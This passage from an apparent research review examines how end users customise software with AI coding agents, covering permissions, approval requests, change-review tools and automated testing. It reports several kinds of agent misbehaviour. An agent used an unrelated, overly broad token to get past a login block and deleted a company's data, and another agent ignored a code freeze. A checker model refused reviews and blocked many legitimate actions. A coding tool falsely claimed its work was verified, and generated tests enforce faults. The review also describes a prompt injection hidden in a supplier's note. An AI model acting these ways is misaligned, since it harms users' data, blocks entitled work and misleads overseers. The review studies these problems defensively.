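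| Interfaces that participants approved | First half of session | Second half of session |
|---|---|---|
| With rules | 74% | 61% |
| Without rules | 71% | 33% |

The rules seem to have prevented much of the decline, but they also caused problems. Some carried over into tasks where they did not belong. One participant, after switching from comparing the cost of living to choosing a research lab, rejected three interfaces in a row that still used the housing rules. The number of rules also grew, from an average of 15 in the first quarter of a session to 102 in the last. The system added many of them itself without the user noticing. The two participants with the most rules had the lowest approval rates, 33% and 50%.

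Maru combines stated and enforced limits. The model receives the rules in its instructions and may misapply them, but its output must fit a fixed set of components. When a user drags or sorts something directly, the program makes that change without calling the model, so nothing else gets regenerated. Maru organises information on a screen, so the study provides little evidence about rules for what software does on a user's behalf.

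### Putting new code in a module

If a feature needs real code, the system can keep that code separate from the original program, as the email assistant of Sreedhar and colleagues does with its feature bundles. If the system accepts only a new bundle and blocks changes to the inbox's files, the model can't rewrite the inbox while adding a newsletter page.

A module is in one way a looser limit than a structured description, because it can contain code that no catalogue would allow. It is also a stronger limit in that the original code stays unchanged even if the module is badly wrong. The drawback, as with older plugins, is that a module can attach only where the developer has provided for it. A mail program might let modules add pages but not change how the inbox sorts messages.

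Even if a module's code is kept separate, the module can still damage the member records if it has write access to them, and every page that displays those records will then show the damage. Limiting this damage requires permissions on the data.

### Permissions the model cannot override

The principle of least privilege, long established in computer security, is that a program should get only the access it needs to do its job. Developers normally decide what access a program needs. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out that an agent may have no developer to decide this, only a user who typed a request and may know nothing about security.

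*Progent* (2025) describes one way to enforce permissions outside the model. Whenever an agent tries to use a tool, such as one that sends email, the system checks the attempt against a list of rules to allow or block it, and blocks anything that no rule covers. If a malicious message tricks the agent into trying to send the user's inbox to a stranger, the email won't go out unless a rule allows it. The same attempt under the same rules always gets the same result, whereas a model may or may not follow an instruction. However, Progent uses a model to write the rules and update them during a task, so the system can strictly enforce a wrong rule.

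An enforced limit can also be too wide. Notebookcheck reports that in 2026 an agent in the code editor Cursor deleted stored data belonging to PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms. The incident took nine seconds. The agent was working in a test environment when a login problem stopped it. It searched for another way in and found an access token, a kind of digital key, in an unrelated file. The token was meant for managing web domains, but it allowed any operation, including deletion.

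After the 2025 deletion, Replit began automatically separating development databases from production databases, according to Fortune (2025). It also developed a planning-only mode in which users can work with the agent without risking live code. An agent with no connection to the live database can't delete it, even if it fails to follow a code freeze. However, any task that needs the live data then requires a separate step.

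Some products have a second model decide whether to allow each action. This model is separate from the agent and can block it, but the decision still depends on a model's judgement. The permission study by Yang and colleagues tested the checkers in three coding products. Given the users' original requests, the checkers approved between 54% and 93% of out-of-scope actions. When the scope was stated, they approved far fewer of these and also blocked fewer legitimate actions, but they still missed between 8% and 26% of the actions that had broken unstated rules.

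Switching Claude Code's checker to a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, did not solve the problem. The checker missed only one of 24 out-of-scope actions, compared with 10 with its usual model. But Opus 5.5 refused to answer whenever it was prompted for a closer review, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. In another set of tasks, the number of legitimate actions the checker blocked rose from 23 with the usual model to 134 with Opus 5.5, out of 224.

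A system can also ask the user for permission before continuing. Qu and colleagues found that OpenHands, which does this, overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs, depending on the model. For three more permissive products, the range was 5.4% to 27.7%. The difference was large even when the products ran the same model, so how a product handles permission matters as well as which model it runs. But frequent questions interrupt the work, and someone who can't read code may struggle to judge the action they are asked to approve.

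Most of this evidence concerns what an agent does while it works on a task. In generative customisation, the code that the model writes keeps running after the task ends, so the finished feature also needs its own permissions. Otherwise, a system might prevent the model from accessing payment records while it builds a feature, then install the feature with full access to them.

### What the reminder button may touch

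To send reminders, the treasurer's button has to know who owes money, but it has no reason to change a payment or touch the member list. Suppose the club's app installs the button as a separate module with these permissions:

| Part of the app | What the reminder feature may do |
|---|---|
| Payment records | Read them, but not write to them |
| Member list and its page | Nothing |
| Mail service | Send the reminder to a member, at most once a day |
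| Everything else | Nothing |

The button doesn't need the member list to find email addresses, because it can pass a member's number to the app's mail service, which looks up the address. If the button's code tries to save the list in a new order, the app blocks it. The model can't add a sorting command to the list's page either, because the app locks that page's code while the model builds the module. The treasurer's request didn't say whether pressing the button twice should send everyone two emails, and the daily limit now prevents that.

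The treasurer shouldn't have to write this table. The app could derive it from the request and show it in a sentence: "This button can read payments and send reminders, but it can't change payments or the member list." If a model derives the permissions, it may get them wrong, so the app should give the button very little access at first and ask before adding more. If the treasurer later wants the button to note the date of each reminder in the payment record, the app would have to block that or ask for permission to write there. It could also give the button a separate place to store the dates, which would keep the payment records read-only.

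These permissions would have kept the member list in order, but the button could still email only the 15 members who have paid nothing, because a button with that mistake needs no more access than a correct one.

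## Reviewing a change before accepting it

Even with the permissions set out above, the reminder button can email the wrong group, so the treasurer has to notice the mistake before any email goes out. A system can give the user four chances to do so: a plan before the model starts, a pause at each step, a preview of what the finished change will do, and a diff of everything the model altered. A plan is easy to correct because the model hasn't built anything yet, but it describes only the intended change. A diff shows the actual change, but only after the model has finished making it, and a user who can't read code may learn little from it.

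According to *When Should Users Check?* (2025), the dominant practice is for the agent to work from start to finish and for the user to inspect only the final result.

### Plans that look right

Plans are usually in ordinary language, so end users can read them, but they may not be able to spot a bad one. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people using an assistant that planned everyday tasks and then carried them out in a simulation. Half of the participants could edit the plan, and half, assigned independently, could check and correct each action as the assistant worked. Everyone did the same six tasks, three of which had a flawed plan.

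Most people trusted the flawed plans, including 79% to 97% of those who couldn't edit them, depending on the task and the group. One task was to buy 10,000 euros and then sell 5,000 dollars. The plan put both transactions into a single step, but the assistant could perform only one action per step, so it missed one of them. A tutorial had explained the one-action limit, but only 10% to 13% of the people who could edit the plan got a correct result, and nobody else did.

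Editing also damaged plans that had nothing wrong with them. The three sound plans started with the top quality score of 5 and averaged between 4.3 and 4.8 after editing. In a task about setting alarms, 89% to 95% of results were correct when people left the plan alone, compared with 75% to 82% when they could edit it.

Checking each action was more useful in a trip-planning task, where the assistant often chose an itinerary that didn't fit the request. The checks raised the share of correct results from 3–6% to 22–23%. He and colleagues conclude that involving users during execution helps more consistently than involving them in planning, but trip planning was the only task in which involving them during execution made a significant difference. The assistant ran on GPT-3.5, now a very old model. Newer models write better plans, but their flawed plans may look just as convincing.

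Asking the model to improve its plan may not help users judge the plan. *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025), a small exploratory study, found signs that refining a plan can raise people's trust without making them better at evaluating plans.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent reject 39% of the plans it presents, but only 3% of its requests for permission to act. Many of these users are programmers, and a rejection may mean only that the user changed their mind.

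A plan to "add a button that emails everyone who hasn't paid" would be useless to the treasurer because it repeats the ambiguous words. The plan would need to specify an interpretation, such as "email members whose payments add up to zero".

### Changed lines, changed cells and the rule behind them

An ordinary diff lists the lines that the model removed and added. The diff would include the treasurer's mistake, perhaps as `total_paid == 0` among dozens of new lines, but a treasurer who doesn't read code would not recognise it.

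Showing users a visual view of a change instead of lines of code doesn't necessarily make the change easy to check. Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, first gave eight people a simple Excel agent that paused after each step, described what it had done and highlighted every cell affected. The participants used it to work out the cost of restocking a food warehouse. Four said the highlighting didn't show how the agent had arrived at the values. They could click on a cell to see its formula, but this was impractical over a large range.

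Sabouri and colleagues propose a semantic diff, which shows the rule or formula behind a change, the data it uses and how far its effects reach. If one lookup formula fills 500 cells, the user sees that formula with an explanation and the range it fills, rather than 500 highlighted cells. This makes some errors much easier to find. For example, a formula that takes prices from last year's column may produce 500 plausible prices. Checking a few of them by eye might not reveal the mistake, but seeing the name of the source column would.

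The user still has to understand the rule. A system can translate a formula into words, but a model's translation may not match what the formula does. A short rule can also seem right while covering the wrong cases, as "hasn't paid" does, so the user needs to see which people or records it selects. A display that shows only the main rule may leave out a small unrequested change elsewhere.

### A spreadsheet agent that pauses

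Sabouri and colleagues built these ideas into PISTA, the spreadsheet agent mentioned earlier, which works in a panel beside an Excel sheet. It shows its plan and list of requirements, then carries out the task in steps.

The eight early participants found very small steps tedious and very large ones hard to check. PISTA therefore pauses when it changes data or the logic of a calculation, for example by writing a formula, and when it makes a decision that affects later steps, such as whether to summarise the data in a pivot table or with formulas. It groups the smaller operations needed for each change into the same step. At each pause, the panel explains the step and shows the formula, the cells it reads and the cells it fills.

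The user can then continue, ask a question or make a local edit, such as "use three decimal places", which applies only to the current step. If later steps depend on the edit, PISTA creates a branch in which it works them out again from the edited version. It keeps the original sequence, so the user can switch between the two and compare the results. Five of the eight early participants had hesitated to edit anything because they couldn't predict how later steps would change, and there was no way to revert a step. Branching was the most popular feature in the main study, used by 15 of the 16 participants.

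The 16 participants were twelve graduate students and four finance professionals. Each did one task with PISTA and another with a plain agent that made all its changes at once and then summarised them. The tasks came from questions on Excel forums, and each had five requirements. Afterwards, participants explained what the agent had done and why. The researchers counted the relevant points in each explanation, such as naming a formula, giving the reason for a change or identifying an error.

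| Average per participant | PISTA | Plain agent |
|---|---|---|
| Share of requirements met | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Problems detected | 2.12 | 1.75 |
| Points in the explanation | 4.38 | 2.94 |
| Prompts, apparently including local edits | 3.18 | 4.00 |
| Prompts, probably excluding local edits | 2.19 | 4.00 |
| Words per prompt | 12.9 | 27.6 |

The paper gives two prompt counts for PISTA, 3.18 and 2.19, without explaining the difference. The higher count seems to include edits, since it goes with a chart that separates ordinary prompts from edits. The lower count probably leaves them out. The gap of about one prompt fits the paper's remark that people replaced repeated prompts with a single edit. If this reading is right, PISTA saved less than one prompt per session when edits are counted. The paper reports a significant difference only for the lower count.

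Sabouri and colleagues conclude that meaningful oversight requires people to take part in an agent's decisions as it makes them, and that better ways of reviewing finished work are not enough. Their results support a weaker claim. With PISTA, participants could explain the changes more fully and felt more in control, but the spreadsheets were hardly any better. Success differed by about a seventh of one requirement, and both agents left nearly half of the requirements unmet. With only 16 participants and widely scattered scores, the study could have missed a real difference in either direction.

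The plain agent was also a poor test of reviewing finished work, because it offered only a summary. A fairer comparison would have given people the same formulas, explanations and cell ranges after the agent had finished. Without that comparison, it's impossible to tell whether the pauses helped or only the extra information did. Some participants may have given fuller explanations because they were repeating what they had read in the panel.

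PISTA also made people trust the agent more, which isn't obviously good when the results are about the same. One participant "didn't feel the need to be as thorough" in checking. Only six people used the display of formulas and cell ranges, the feature closest to a semantic diff. Most participants often used language models, so less experienced people might cope less well with the pauses.

Pausing between steps suits spreadsheets because each step produces something the user can look at. Half-written code for a reminder button may have nothing meaningful to show, so it probably makes more sense to let the model finish and then review the rule it wrote.

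### Mapping what an agent changed

In larger programs, a list of altered files gives little idea of how a change affects the whole. Sahni, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present Rasoi, a tool that maps a program's main parts and their connections. After a coding agent changes the program, the map marks what the agent added, modified or removed. The user can start with the whole system and zoom in on one part. Twelve developers used Rasoi on their own projects for a week.

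One of the developers had asked an agent to make an Android accessibility service "more robust". The agent also removed a short sound that warned users about problems. The developer noticed because the summary beside the map showed a "-1", meaning one removed item, and the request had not involved removing anything. This kind of unrequested change is hard to find by trying out the app, because nothing looks wrong on the screen and the missing sound matters only when a warning is due.

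Another developer had asked an agent to split a web app into separate modules. Before the developer ran the code, the map showed no new parts, which suggested that something had gone wrong. The attempted split had broken the app.

Ten of the twelve participants said Rasoi made them more confident in their own understanding of the program, but only two said it increased their trust in the agent. That seems a good result for a review tool, which should help users judge a change correctly whether or not the agent is reliable. Eight participants found the map most useful at particular moments, such as after a large change, rather than all the time.

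All participants regularly used coding agents and knew how programs fit together. An end user would probably need a map of pages, buttons, rules and data instead of software modules. A plain count of removed items might be easier to adapt for end users, because anyone can ask why something is gone when they only wanted an addition. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether an ordinary diff would have revealed the missing sound just as well.

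Rasoi also relies on the coding agent to produce the map, following instructions the tool supplies. If the agent leaves something out, the user may never see it. A system for end users would do better to compare the two versions of the software directly.

### What an approval request can catch

Many agents ask for permission before an action with outside effects, such as sending an email or deleting a file. If the request shows the exact action, the user can catch an obvious mistake like a wrong recipient. Other mistakes aren't visible in the action itself. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. Misled by instructions hidden in a supplier's note, the agent copies the full invoice data into a file called `report.csv` and asks to send it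 to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks harmless, so the user has no reason to refuse unless the request also shows where the contents came from.

Hossain and colleagues tested four kinds of request with 80 volunteers, 20 for each kind. Each volunteer judged six harmless actions and six that broke the user's instructions.

| What the request showed | Unsafe actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time |
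|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact action and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The same, plus the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

In the invoice example, the last version would display a statement that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and was about to send it to the auditor. The statement would appear directly above the buttons, with links to the supporting steps, and the user would decide whether the agent's actions broke the rule.

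Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Organising it around the consequence may have helped further, but the estimated difference from the log, after statistical adjustment, was 7.9 percentage points, with a plausible range from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe actions whether they saw the log or the version organised around the consequence. The more informative requests took about twice as long to judge as the short description, and participants found them considerably more demanding.

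The consequence statement comes from a separate program that records what the agent does, so it doesn't depend on the agent's own account. In a test without participants, this program detected 89.2% of violations, so a user who relied on its statements could miss the rest.

These figures probably overstate how well approval requests work, because judging the requests was the participants' only job and half of the actions were unsafe. Real users are trying to get something else done, and they see far fewer unsafe actions.

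### Why people stop reading the requests

Requests that a user should reject can be rare. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes OpenAI's sample of 10,000 actions by its coding agent, Codex. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the area where Codex could act freely. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user under manual approval. An automated reviewer allowed 713 of them and rejected seven. If its decisions were right, a user would have had to read about 100 requests to find each one worth stopping.

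Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. Whether people refuse a dangerous request is a better test. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers, who knew only that they were in a coding study, and replaced one ordinary request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

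Anthropic published these results to support making the automated check the default. The testers also had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, so they may have been less careful than usual, though that doesn't obviously explain why they did worse as the session went on.

Many people avoid approval requests. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses approvals, and 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for system commands. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found a sizeable minority of users who allowed every command starting with the word "python". That permission allows almost anything, because a Python program can delete files or send data.

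Experienced users switch approvals off more often, according to an Anthropic analysis of Claude Code reported in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. New users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from about 5% of the agent's turns to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this to mean that experienced users stop approving every step and intervene when something goes wrong. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). End users may find this strategy harder to follow, because they often can't tell that something is going wrong.

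A similar trend appears in the review of finished code. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that reviewers' approval rate for changes written by agents was 14.5 percentage points higher in the last tenth of their reviews than in the first. The changes had not become smaller, and approval of changes written by people fell over the same period. Some reviewers may have learned, correctly, which agents to trust. But *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approval can also come from habit, tiredness or pressure to finish. A product that treats repeated approval as a sign of trust could remove a check the user still wants.

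Poorly worded approval requests make the problem worse. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents' handling of files. Problems with user approval contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent proceed without asking for approval. In 31, the approval request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, someone who approves `python3 setup.py` agrees to run whatever that file contains.

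Asking people for approval less often does not necessarily make them more careful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people without software backgrounds, who are closer to the end users of customised software than most participants in research on this topic. They supervised 18 actions by an AI agent in a simulated day, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group was asked to approve each action individually, and another relied on an automated reviewer. The rest set their own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and accessing private data.

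The rules cut the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9, but the share of overreach that people blocked was 20 percentage points lower with rules than when they had to approve every action. People had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions later. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group, people had approved 133 themselves. Yan compared the three designs as a whole, so the study doesn't show why people with rules approved more. It suggests that end users find it hard to say in advance what an agent may do, and that they can let a lot of overreach through even when they get a moderate number of requests.

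It therefore seems better to ask for the user's approval only before actions with serious consequences, especially those that are hard to undo, and to make each request informative.

### Fifteen names where the treasurer expected 40

The reminder button sends emails that nobody can recall, so it is worth one careful review. Before installing it, the club's app could run the button's rule on the real payment records without sending anything and show the treasurer the result:

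| Part of the review | What the treasurer sees |
|---|---|
| Original request | "A button that reminds everyone who hasn't paid" |
| Rule | Email members whose payments add up to zero |
| Data used | Payment records |
| Will get an email | 15 members, with their names |
| Won't get an email | 25 who have paid in part and 160 who have paid in full |
| Also changed | The order of the member list |

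A treasurer who knows that 40 people owe money will see at once that 15 is too few, but one who doesn't might accept it, so the app should also show who is left out. Seeing the 25 members who have paid in part on that list would reveal the misunderstanding even to a treasurer who doesn't know the total. The last row shows the unrequested change, if the app's permissions haven't already blocked it.

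The app has to produce the list of names with the same code that the button will use. If a model separately worked out who "hasn't paid", it might interpret the words differently and list all 40, and the treasurer would approve a button that still emailed 15. The app should also fill in the last row by comparing the complete old and new versions, since a model's summary of its own work might omit the member list.

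The list of names can go out of date if a member pays the full amount between the preview and the mailing, so the app should update it before sending anything. It could show the recipients again whenever the treasurer presses the button. That is unlikely to become a nuisance if the treasurer uses the button once a month, but if it sent dozens of messages a day, the treasurer would probably stop reading the list.

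A preview also can't show what the rule will do with a refund if nobody has had one yet, so checking that requires a test with made-up records.

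## Testing whether the changed software does what was meant

A test can cover cases that a preview on today's records would miss, such as a refund or an overpayment. Somebody makes up the data, decides what the result should be, then runs the feature and checks whether the output matches. Choosing the cases and the right answers is usually harder than running the feature, and if a model chooses both, its tests may pass despite its own mistakes.

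### Failures that leave the software running

Silent failures most need testing because the software gives no other sign of them. Vir, Chilton and colleagues (2026), in *FlowCheck*, collected examples by building the same four web apps with three coding systems. They used the models Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V3, and Lovable, a commercial service that builds apps from prompts. The apps were a scheduler for workshop speakers, a task board, a shop and an image gallery. Using the same prompts for every system, the researchers generated a first version of each app, then added a feature, reorganised the app and changed a feature. They wrote down what they expected before generating anything, then checked the apps by hand.

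They found 23 distinct failures, with at least one in every app and every system, and grouped them into five categories:

| Kind of failure | Example |
|---|---|
| The output doesn't match the data or action behind it | Clicking a thumbnail in the gallery opened a different image |
| A later request removes an earlier rule | After a request to allow several speakers per slot, the scheduler also let one speaker occupy several slots |
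| The interface offers something that doesn't work | The task board had an area for setting cards aside, but dropping a card there did nothing |
| A change breaks something that worked | Cards stopped showing their status when the task board became a whiteboard |
| The app doesn't save or restore data properly | The gallery saved favourites by position, so after a reload it marked different images |

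A user would probably notice the wrong image at the first click. All three systems dropped the scheduling rule, and that is much easier to miss. Someone who has just asked for several speakers per slot will try adding a second speaker, and that works. They would find the fault only by booking the same speaker twice, which they have no reason to try because they believe the app forbids it. The problem with the favourites appears only after a reload.

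Testing only the new feature is therefore not enough. Programmers also repeat tests of older features after each change, which they call regression testing.

The study doesn't show how often such failures happen, because it doesn't report how many expectations the apps met. The researchers also wrote the prompts themselves, and newer models may do better.

### Trying everything by hand

End users can test software by using it and seeing what happens. Mancas and Mancas (2026), in *Recursively Testing and Vibe Debugging*, did this very thoroughly with a school-trip management app they had generated with Google AI Studio. One of them is a computer engineer, but the other, who is not a developer, did about 80% of the work. They wrote all their prompts in Romanian.

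The tool repeatedly reported success too early. After the first list of corrections, it described everything as "fully implemented, verified and successfully compiled". But reports still lacked the requested group totals, Microsoft Access couldn't open the backup files, and the app still accepted birth dates in the future. After the second list, the tool again reported that it had completed and verified everything, but one exported script looked for a file under a different name from the one the app had given it.

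The most dangerous fault was in the database structure, where AI Studio had set every link between tables to pass deletions on. Deleting one county could therefore delete its towns and their schools, classes and trips, removing hundreds of rows from seven other tables. Nobody had asked for this, and the tool hadn't reported it. The engineer examined the database structure, but a non-developer working alone might have discovered the problem only after deleting a county.

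Testing and reporting faults took the pair more than 56 hours, while AI Studio worked for 3 hours and 19 minutes. They spent more than 20 of their hours on a final round, retesting the whole app to make sure the corrections hadn't broken anything. They found no new faults and called the result "bug-free", but testing by hand can only show that the app works in the cases somebody tried. The evidence also comes from a single app, judged by the people who made it. A reminder button needs far less testing, but someone who changes their software every week can't retest all of it every time.

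### Who checks

In *From Prompting to Verification*, Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026) surveyed 162 people who practise vibe coding, which means making software by describing it to a model and judging the result mainly by running it. A third were non-developers, a third novices and a third professional developers. The only respondents who said they never checked the generated code before using it were non-developers. About 45% of professionals said they always checked it.

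When something went wrong, non-developers were more likely than professionals to reprompt instead of debugging, and to give up because they couldn't understand the code. But all the groups had similar opinions of the code's quality, and tended to agree that generated code is useful for quick prototypes but often flawed. Most end users would therefore learn little from a general warning that the code may be wrong. A way to check the code without reading it would probably help them more.

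These habits are self-reported, and respondents may have understood "checking" differently. A professional might mean reading the code, while a non-developer might mean trying the feature. The groups were also less distinct than their names suggest. Fawzy and colleagues could compare 96 people's answers over four weeks, and 25 of those people put themselves in a different group the second time.

The difference between groups was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for how long people had been vibe coding, how many hours a week they spent on it, and how much they coded without it. People who did more coding of their own checked more often. Practice may therefore matter more than being a professional developer, though a survey can't show that practice causes checking.

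*Vibe Coding in Practice* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2025), an earlier review of 101 blog posts, forum discussions and articles, found many accounts of people who skipped testing or asked the AI to check its own work. The paper can't show how common these habits are, because its selection criteria favoured accounts of people who did little testing or review.

### Tests that agree with the mistake

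A programmer can automate much of this work. An automated test is a small program that runs part of the software on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. It takes almost no effort to repeat, and a model can write it.

Tests are becoming more common in vibe-coded software. In *Do Vibe-Coded Projects Contain Tests?*, Hora, Montandon and Petrillo (2026) examined 335 public projects whose creators described them as vibe-coded. They found tests in 42.9% of the projects created in 2025 and in 72.2% of those created in October and November 2026. They suggest that coding agents may now write tests as a by-product of checking their own changes. They didn't assess the quality of the tests.

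A test is only as good as its expected result. Testers call the source of that result the oracle, and the difficulty of finding a reliable one the oracle problem. If a model works out the expected result by reading the code, the code becomes its own oracle. For the treasurer's button, the model would find a rule that selects members whose payments add up to zero. It might then write a test in which someone who has paid in part should get no email, and the faulty button would pass.

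Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured how often this happens. They took 145 past changes to three large open-source projects and inserted small faults near the changed code. They kept only faults that the projects' own tests missed but some other test could detect. The model Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote tests for the changed code. It saw the faulty version but never the correct one. The researchers ran each test on both versions, with these results:

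| On the faulty code | On the correct code | What the test does | Share of tests, by project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Passes | Reveals the fault | 2.4–4.8% |
| Passes | Fails | Enforces the fault | 8.4–16.9% |
| Passes | Passes | Misses the fault | 41.4–69.5% |
| Fails | Fails | Is itself wrong or unusable | 15.9–37.0% |

In every project, the tests required the faulty behavior several times as often as they revealed the fault. One inserted fault reversed a check for a missing setting, so ordinary use of a function caused an error, and the generated test treated that error as correct.

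A test that enforces a fault does more harm later, because it fails when somebody corrects the fault and makes the correction look like the mistake. In a replay of the projects' later history, between 83% and 91% of the fault-enforcing tests still accepted their faults at the end. Unlike a programmer, most end users can't read the test and work out whether it or the code is wrong.

Charoosaei and colleagues used artificial faults and a small model. The tests were also meant to pass and to cover the changed lines, so the figures don't show how well a model finds faults when asked to look for them. But this is a common method of generating tests, and tools that use it normally keep only the tests that pass. They would have discarded the few tests that revealed a fault.

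Models are better at finding inputs that trigger faults than at recognising wrong results. Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, had five models write short programs and collected 6,066 that contained faults most tests would not expose. Generated tests triggered a wrong result in 32% to 39% of these programs, depending on how the researchers selected the tests, but identified the result as wrong in only 1–2%. The researchers had excluded more than 43,000 easier faults, so the tests would do much better on faulty programs in general.

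Hiding the code from the model can help. When Hamidi and colleagues had a model write the expected results from the task description alone, detection improved by about 6.6 percentage points on average. *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (Ma and Eistv, 2026) reports a small pilot in which five models were given plain-language requirements related to ten real bugs, but not the code. The models' expected results agreed more closely with the requirements than with the program's behaviour.

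Ma and Eistv wrote each requirement after comparing the faulty and corrected versions, so it described the behaviour that had gone wrong, which an end user's request rarely does.

### Testing an app against the request

A model can also test the finished software through its screens, judging the results against the user's request. In *Automated Functional Testing for Malleable Mobile Application Driven from User Intent*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) imagine app makers producing a separate version of an app for each user who asks for a change. They built Aladdin to test such versions before delivery.

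Suppose a user wants a notes app to support Bengali. Aladdin uses GPT-5 to rate how likely each button is to lead to the new feature and explores the most promising ones first. It might go through the settings to the appearance page and find the language menu there. It then writes and runs a script that opens the menu, scrolls to Bengali and selects it. Finally, it compares the app before and after, checking, for example, that the headings have changed to Bengali.

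The researchers implemented 34 requests from app reviews in six Android apps, then gave Aladdin 80 correct versions and 64 faulty ones. Aladdin accepted 65 of the correct versions (81%) and rejected 57 of the faulty ones (89%), taking about four minutes per version. A user would have to wait while somebody re-examined the 15 correct versions it rejected.

Aladdin was weakest on the faults that most resemble silent failures, those in which the new feature ran but produced the wrong result. When the researchers tested each stage of Aladdin separately, it caught 72% of the 25 faulty versions of this kind, compared with 97% of the 33 in which the feature was present but nobody could activate it.

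Wang and colleagues also assume that requests are clear, but "a button that reminds everyone who hasn't paid" is ambiguous. If the model that wrote the button took this to mean only members who have paid nothing, the model that tests it may do the same. The test would then pass, but Richter and Papadakis's results suggest that this agreement would be little evidence that the models were right. Testing against the request can show that the software does what the model took the request to mean, but it can't reliably show that the model understood the user.

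### Stating an expectation by clicking

FlowCheck, a tool that Vir and colleagues built after their study of silent failures, lets users specify the expected result themselves. It adds a layer on top of a web app, where the user completes the template "When I take [action], these update: [component]" by clicking on parts of the screen. Stored data and outside services have nothing to click on, so FlowCheck lists them. Users can combine expectations with words such as "and" or "not", and a review panel draws lines from each action to its expected effects.

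FlowCheck first gives an identifier to every element that lacks one, so that it can connect the screen with the code. It turns the user's clicks into a constraint, a formal statement of what the app must or must not do. It then translates the constraint into queries for CodeQL, which turns source code into a searchable database of the paths the app can take and how data moves through it. FlowCheck reports whether the code satisfies the constraint and, if not, which query failed. It doesn't run the app or use a model to judge the code, so the same code and constraint always give the same result.

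The paper's main example is a shop with a field for promotional codes and an "Apply" button. A customer types a valid code, clicks the button and sees the message "Discount applied!", but the total stays the same. The user's expectation becomes this constraint:

P(w(total, r(promoInput)) | A(applyPromoBtn)) = 1

Here A(applyPromoBtn) means the user clicks "Apply", r(promoInput) means the app reads the promotional-code field, and w(total, …) means the app uses whatever follows the comma to write a new value to the total. FlowCheck currently allows P, which looks like a probability, to be only 1 (the effect must happen on every path through the code) or 0 (it must never happen). The whole constraint means "Whenever I click Apply, the app must update the total using the code I typed."

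FlowCheck finds the code that runs when somebody clicks the button, called the handler and written h. It then combines three checks, all of which must pass:

path_exists(h, total) ∧ all_paths_write(h, total) ∧ source_set(h, total, {promoInput})

The constraints require that at least one path through the handler writes to the total, that every path does so, and that the value comes from the promotional-code field. The faulty handler reads the code that the customer typed. If it is SAVE20, the handler fetches the current total, multiplies it by 0.8 and displays the success message. For a $50 cart, it calculates the new total of $40, but the line that should save this total is missing and no line displays it. FlowCheck finds paths that end without writing to the total, so the code fails the check. The success message makes no difference because the constraints don't cover it.

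Taken literally, this constraint would also reject a sensible repair. If a customer mistypes the code, the total should stay the same, but "every path" includes that case. The check on where the value comes from could also fail, because the new total is calculated from the old one and the promotional code only determines whether the discount applies. The language lets users add conditions and name other sources, but they have to realise that these are needed. Someone who thinks only of the successful case could get a warning about correct code and not understand why.

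### Thirty faults out of thirty

To evaluate FlowCheck, Vir and colleagues generated four small web apps modelled on Amazon, Twitter, Airbnb and Slack. They wrote 14 to 21 constraints for each, then had a coding agent introduce faults that broke about half of them. FlowCheck found all 30 faults and raised no false alarms.

For comparison, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini Pro to find bugs in the same code, giving each model three prompts of increasing detail. Claude with the most detailed prompt did best, finding 26 of the 30 faults. Most other model and prompt combinations found far fewer.

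The models were good at spotting a wrong value or a missing update in a short piece of code. They often missed faults that affected only one of several paths, such as a booking page that updated the price for up to four guests but not for more. They also missed faults that involved two handlers. In the Amazon-like shop, for example, applying a promotional code cleared a summary that the checkout needed, but neither piece of code looked wrong on its own.

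A more detailed prompt didn't always help, because the models sometimes found a fault and then dismissed it. For example, one model found that some products were missing a limit on the quantity a customer could order, but classed this as "likely intentional". A user who relies on a model's review may therefore never learn of a fault that the model found.

The score of 30 out of 30 shows that FlowCheck's translation and queries work on these apps. It is much weaker evidence of how many faults an end user would find. The researchers created the faults to break constraints that FlowCheck could express, and FlowCheck had those constraints to work from. The models had at most a feature list and general advice on what to check. Each combination of model and prompt ran only once, so some of the differences between combinations may be due to chance. Newer models would probably find more of the faults.

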